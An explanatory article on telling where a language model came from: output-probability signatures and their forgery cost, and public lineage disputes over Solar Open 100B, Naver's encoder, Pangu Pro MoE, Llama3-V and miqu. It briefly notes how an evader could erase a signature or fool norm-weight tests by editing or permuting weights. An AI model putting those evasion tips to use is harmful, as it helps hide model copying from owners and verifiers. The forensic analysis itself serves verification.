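It may be much harder to fake a model's exact output probabilities than its style. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) uses the geometry of these probabilities. In a model that ends with RMSNorm, the final normalisation puts every hidden state on a sphere, apart from a tiny correction. The norm's weights and the output matrix then stretch that sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse. The scores for possible next words always lie on this ellipse, which differs from model to model. A verifier can therefore check whether an output could have come from a particular model, even if the owner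 never added a watermark.

To forge the signature, an outsider would first have to work out the ellipse from the model's answers. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) puts the number of queries on the order of d³, where d is the size of the hidden state. For d = 4,096, that is about 69 billion queries. That many would be expensive, but the difficulty grows only polynomially with d, much more slowly than cryptographers usually require. This difficulty also protects only closed models, because anyone with the weights can calculate the ellipse directly.

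The 2026 paper proposes a signature based on how a model ranks possible next tokens, and proves that forging the parameters behind this signature is hard. For both signatures, it is still unknown whether someone could fake an individual output without knowing the parameters. This matters because a forger might need only a few convincing outputs.

Any change to the weights completely changes the ranking signature, so a fine-tuned copy would no longer match its parent. The 2025 paper reports that modifying a model erases its ellipse signature too. But given the geometry above, the ellipse should survive fine-tuning that doesn't change the final norm or output matrix, as is the case with many LoRA adapters. An evader could still remove it by slightly changing either one.

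These signatures are therefore more useful for catching a dishonest supplier than for tracing a model's descendants. The ellipse test also works only if the service returns probabilities. In 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that did so, and only for a few models.

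## Public disputes over where a model came from

In public disputes, a company's reputation or government funding can depend on lineage evidence. These disputes are a poor measure of how accurate the evidence is, because they leave out copies that nobody notices and suspicions that someone checks and quietly drops. They can't show how often developers copy models or how often accusers are wrong, but they do show which evidence people found persuasive.

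### The accusation against Solar Open 100B

On December 30, 2025, the South Korean startup Upstage presented Solar Open 100B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 100 billion weights. Upstage was one of five teams in a government project to build AI models that don't depend on foreign technology. The teams had to train their models "from scratch", and the government planned to eliminate one team in January.

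On January 1, Ko Seok-hyun, who runs another Korean startup, Sionic AI, accused Upstage of deriving its model from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. He had found a similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm parameters, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. These are the learned weights of the normalisation step, written ωₖ in the RMSNorm formula earlier. (Both models use RMSNorm, a variant of LayerNorm.)

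Upstage held a public session in Seoul the next day. DigitalToday reports that about 70 people attended and about 2,000 watched the livestream. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and demanded an apology.

Ko apologised within a day or so. He accepted that the cosine similarity of these values can't by itself show that two models share weights, according to Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention*. DigitalToday quotes him apologising for going public without checking his grounds more rigorously.

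### Why the norm weights matched

Norm weights usually start at 1 and mostly stay positive during training. Two lists of positive numbers point in roughly the same direction even if they have nothing else in common. Take

a = (1.2, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8) and b = (1.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.8).

Their dot product is 4.00 and each has a squared length of 4.16, so their cosine is 0.96. Subtracting the average, 1, from every entry leaves (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2), which have a dot product of zero, so the high cosine came entirely from the shared average.

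The same happens with longer lists. Suppose two independent lists each have d entries with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Their expected dot product is dμ², and their expected squared length is d(μ² + σ²), so

cosine ≈ μ² / (μ² + σ²).

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.18, this gives 1/1.0324, or about 0.97, which is close to the figure in the accusation. Subtracting each list's average before computing the cosine gives the Pearson correlation. For independent lists as long as these norms (4,096 numbers), the correlation's typical magnitude is about 0.016.

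The actual averages were about 0.3 to 0.4 for Solar Open and about 1 for GLM-4.5-Air. The difference doesn't matter because cosine similarity doesn't depend on a list's overall scale, only on how widely its entries vary relative to their average.

Ko's company, Sionic AI, later published a correction. *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* compares the disputed pair with a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air and with Phi-3.5-MoE, an independent Microsoft model. The table gives the results for the norm before each attention block.

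| Pair | Relation | Cosine | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | Fine-tune and parent | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The Microsoft model had a higher cosine similarity to each of the other two models than they had to each other. Ko could have found this before making the accusation by testing a single independent model.

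Sionic AI also compared every Solar layer with every GLM layer. The average cosine similarity was 0.950 for layers in the same position and 0.940 for all other pairs. In a copy, layers in the same position should match much better than other pairs, as they did for INTELLECT-3. Fine-tuning had changed more than 90% of the norm weights in INTELLECT-3's first three layers, but by so little that the correlation stayed close to 1.

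The correction also contains a mistake. It reports a cosine of 0.99 for one layer of the disputed pair, which is impossible if 47 layers average 0.950 with the reported standard deviation of 0.0012. But that layer's Pearson correlation is only 0.02, so the main conclusion still holds.

A Pearson correlation near zero doesn't prove that Solar Open is independent, because an evader could get that result with a function-preserving change such as reordering the hidden state. Sionic AI accepts that norm weights alone can't settle the question and recommends HuRef and REEF instead. HuRef would be a reasonable next test, but REEF is so prone to false matches that it could easily have led to another false accusation.

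### Upstage's weaker arguments

Kim was right that the comparison covered very little of the model. Solar Open has 48 layers with two norms each, and those norms contain 393,216 of its 102.6 billion weights, or about 0.0004%. But he also said that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. That doesn't follow, because Ko's comparison hadn't examined those weights.

Kim also argued that Solar Open had its own tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. The two models' vocabularies shared about 80,000 tokens, which is 41% of Solar Open's 196,000 and 53% of the other model's 150,000. Both figures are below the 70% that Kim gave as typical for tokenizers of the same family.

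This is good evidence that Upstage built a separate tokenizer, but weaker evidence about the weights. A developer can copy a model, give it a new tokenizer and embedding table, and keep the other layers. The 80,000 shared tokens would make it easier to check for such copying with AWM, which needs far fewer shared tokens.

### Training records as evidence of independence

The training records were a more direct response to the accusation. A model with random weights spreads its probability roughly evenly over the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, its loss should start near ln(196,608), or about 12.2, and fall as training continues. A fine-tuned copy would normally start with a much lower loss and do well on benchmarks from the beginning.

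According to KoreaTechDesk, Kim's records showed a high initial loss that gradually fell, and rising scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The gradual improvement is more convincing evidence of training from scratch than the high initial loss, because a copied model with a new, untrained embedding table could also start with a high loss but would probably recover much faster.

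A few days later, Upstage's Solar Team published more detail in *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). Pre-training, the main stage of training, used 19.7 trillion tokens and 480 GPUs, with a target of three months. The report gives a speed of 4,000 tokens per second when training moved to these GPUs and 7,200 after improvements. These figures make sense only if they are per GPU. The 480 GPUs would then process all the tokens in about 119 days at the lower speed or 66 days at the higher, so the three-month target is plausible.

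The report also gives Solar Open's benchmark scores during training. The model matched GLM's base model on English benchmarks after about 11 trillion training tokens and on Korean benchmarks after 17.8 trillion. A copy of GLM would probably have started much closer to that level.

These records came from the company under suspicion, and a dishonest developer can forge training records. Upstage had only a day to prepare its reply, which makes a last-minute forgery unlikely, but a developer who planned to copy a model could create false logs in advance. Outside verifiers could strengthen the evidence by resuming training from one checkpoint and checking whether the resulting weights are close to those of the next. They could also run a weight test on the earliest checkpoints, where a copied parent should be easiest to recognise.

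The government had some way to check, because it had supplied the GPUs through the project and a training run of this size should leave usage records. KoreaTechDesk reported that Upstage's model would be verified again. Upstage then advanced to the next phase of the project, along with LG AI Research and SK Telecom.

### Reused code and borrowed answers

Ko deleted his original report and instead claimed that Solar Open appeared to use most of GLM-4.5-Air's training code without crediting it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. Upstage replied that major developers don't publish their training code, so there was nothing to reuse.

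Kim acknowledged that Upstage's inference code, which runs a finished model, used parts of an open-source codebase from Hugging Face. The licence allowed this, and Upstage had updated its licence notice to cite the source accurately.

A Hugging Face user pointed out that the credit was still wrong. Solar Open's code file named the dense version of GLM-4 as its source, but the code was closer to the mixture-of-experts version. Both used the same distinctive variable name in the router, the part that chooses which experts process a token. Upstage agreed, and decided to leave the file in place until Hugging Face's software library included an official version, and then remove it.

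Shared inference code is weak evidence of shared weights. The code specifies which calculations the model performs, but developers can run the same code with weights they trained themselves. Upstage openly described a similar borrowing in its technical report, where it kept its arrangement of experts close to those of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Upstage's model uses eight of 128 experts for each token, plus one shared expert.

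Even if Solar Open inherited no weights from another model, it has a lineage through the model outputs it was trained on, which the argument over weights largely ignored. About 4.5 trillion of its pre-training tokens, or 23%, were synthetic text from Upstage's own Solar Pro 2 and from other open models. In a later stage, Upstage also trained it on worked solutions generated by open models.

GLM-4.5-Air had a documented but indirect role. Upstage collected answers from it and two other models to train a classifier that estimates a question's difficulty, on the premise that capable models tend to disagree on hard questions. Upstage then used the classifier to select training questions, which gives GLM much less influence than training on its answers would.

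### Naver's image encoder

A second dispute in the same government project involved a component that did come from another company. Developers compared the vision encoder in Naver Cloud's HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think with the one in Alibaba's Qwen. The encoder converts images into signals the language model can process. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 99.51%. *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models* (The Asia Business Daily) reports that the Pearson correlation was also high.

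Naver's 99.51% cosine similarity is much stronger evidence of a shared origin than Solar Open's 96.8%. Naver's figure compares encoders, which consist mostly of matrices whose positive and negative entries roughly balance, so two independent encoders should have a cosine similarity close to zero. Solar Open's figure compares normalization weights, which are nearly all positive and so have a high cosine similarity even between independent models.

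Naver confirmed that it had used Alibaba's encoder. It called this a technical decision, compared the encoder to an optic nerve attached to the model's brain, and said it could replace the encoder with its own. The encoder accounted for about 12% of the model's weights.

The admission established where the encoder came from, but not whether using it broke the rules. In early January the science ministry acknowledged that it had set no specific criteria for "from scratch". By January 15 it had decided that Naver failed the requirement to train with newly initialised weights, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). The Asia Business Daily reports that only NC AI would have been eliminated on scores alone. Naver therefore lost its place because of accurate evidence about lineage, under a standard that officials had not spelled out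 a week earlier.

### Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, on June 30, 2025. On July 4, an anonymous group or person called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by upcycling, which turns a dense model into a mixture of experts.

In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), HonestAGI accused Huawei of copying Alibaba's Qwen in its Pangu model. HonestAGI used the attention-statistics method, which compares how the standard deviations of the four attention matrices vary from layer to layer in each model. Zhang (2025) reports a correlation of 0.927 between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B in *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's Qwen*. Huawei's published code also contained a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team.

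A correlation between layer-by-layer statistics can mislead in much the same way as the cosine between norms. If one model's values over four layers are (1, 2, 3, 4) and another's are (2, 3, 5, 6), their correlation is 0.99 because both lists rise. Calculating a correlation involves subtracting each list's average, which removes a shared level but not a shared trend. If independent models often have similar trends from the first layer to the last, they will have high correlations too.

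A verifier needs many independent models to find out how often this happens. HonestAGI's list contained 13 models besides Pangu, but nine were from the Qwen family, three were from the Llama family, and only OLMoE was from a third. In Zeng and colleagues' larger test, the method's scores for independent pairs varied widely.

In *LLM-Fingerprint*, a reply to critics, the accuser, HonestAGI, argued that the similarities were too widespread to be coincidences. It conceded that some models may overlap in two of the four attention matrices, but noted that the similarities also appeared in the feed-forward blocks, the norms and the constant offsets added to queries, keys and values. More matches strengthen the case, but they are not independent evidence. All of these components are trained together in the same network, so a common cause, such as a similar training method, could affect many of them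 at once.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on July 5, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The lab pointed to new architectural features and to training on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Neither rules out copied starting weights, because a developer can load another company's weights onto any suitable chip and build new experts around copied attention matrices.

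Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab also acknowledged referring to other developers' open-source code. This could explain the Qwen copyright notice even if no weights were copied, much as reused code did in the Solar Open case.

HonestAGI's analysis soon disappeared from GitHub, although an archived copy survived, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. The deletion is hard to interpret because the accuser was anonymous, and it doesn't amount to a retraction. In an anonymous post, someone claiming to be a Huawei employee also alleged that the company had used other developers' models to catch up with its rivals, according to Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower*. An employee could know whether this was true, but outsiders had no way to check the post.

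The July 2025 exchange ended without agreement on the model's origin. Better tests could help resolve the dispute without Huawei's cooperation, because the weights of both models are public. One such test, AWM, performed well on upcycled models. Shared training methods would be a much less plausible explanation for a close match between the attention matrices than for a similar trend in their standard deviations.

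### Llama3-V and miqu-1-70b

Two disputes from 2024 ended when the people responsible confirmed the connection between the models. In one, student developers presented Llama3-V as their own model for processing text and images. Users noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from a Chinese team connected with Tsinghua University. The two projects had nearly the same code and configuration, with some names changed.

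The most telling evidence was the MiniCPM team's report that Llama3-V could read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo strips from Tsinghua's collection, and made mistakes similar to those of the team's own model. The team had trained its model to read the characters using images that it had scanned and labelled itself and had not released, so an independent developer would have had no access to them. The ability therefore worked much like a planted fingerprint, although the team had not trained it for that purpose. Nasery and colleagues credit this kind of public testing with getting the model withdrawn. The developers' admission then removed any remaining doubt.

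Users suspected that miqu-1-70b was a leaked Mistral model because its answers resembled those of the company's commercial models. Someone could also have produced that resemblance by distilling a Mistral model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, settled the question by confirming the leak.

Mensch also said that Mistral had built this model by further training Llama 2. His account matches the result of Zhu and colleagues' weight test, which linked miqu to Llama-2-70B. This is a useful check on the test because he knew how the model was made.

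### Distillation accusations in 2026

Accusations of distillation can rest on evidence from outside the suspect model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models in more than 16 million exchanges. Its announcement, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, attributed the accounts to the three companies based on IP addresses, request metadata and other signs from its own service.

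Such records can show who requested answers and how many they received, but not whether a company trained a particular released model on those answers. Tests of a student's writing can provide evidence that it was trained on a teacher's text, but they can't show how the text reached the student. An accuser with both kinds of evidence would have a much stronger case. Anthropic's published evidence was mainly about accounts and traffic, which outsiders can't examine.

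A US government advisory of September 8, 2026 made similar accusations against Chinese companies. In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026). That defence addresses whether distillation is acceptable, but not what any particular company did. Researchers responded more directly to the US claim about Moonshot's Kimi K3, objecting that the US had not presented evidence.

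### How the disputes ended

The table compares the evidence that started each dispute over weights with what later settled it. It includes Rio 3.5 Open, the Brazilian model that turned out to be a blend of two others.

| Model | What raised the suspicion | What settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open 100B | Similar norm weights | Training records, a corrected calculation and the accuser's apology |
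| HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think | Similar encoder weights | Naver's confirmation |
| Pangu Pro MoE | Similar attention statistics and a copyright notice | Nothing in the July 2025 exchange |
| Llama3-V | Matching code and behaviour | A copied ability and the developers' admission |
| miqu-1-70b | Similar answers | Mistral's confirmation |
| Rio 3.5 Open | A 60/40 blend in the weights and answers naming Nex | IplanRio's confirmation |

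Disputes often start with similarity scores because anyone can calculate them once the weights are public. Ko accused Upstage two days after it presented its model, and HonestAGI accused Huawei four days after Huawei's release. A model's developers have much better evidence but may not want to share it. Upstage had a strong incentive to open its records because it could have lost its place in the government project.

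An admission by the suspect is usually stronger evidence than an apology by the accuser. Naver and the developers of Llama3-V confirmed facts that damaged their own position, and they had little reason to invent them. Ko's apology established only that his evidence was inadequate, not that his claim was false. The main evidence for Solar Open's independence is therefore Upstage's training records, which outside verifiers could still test against the published weights.
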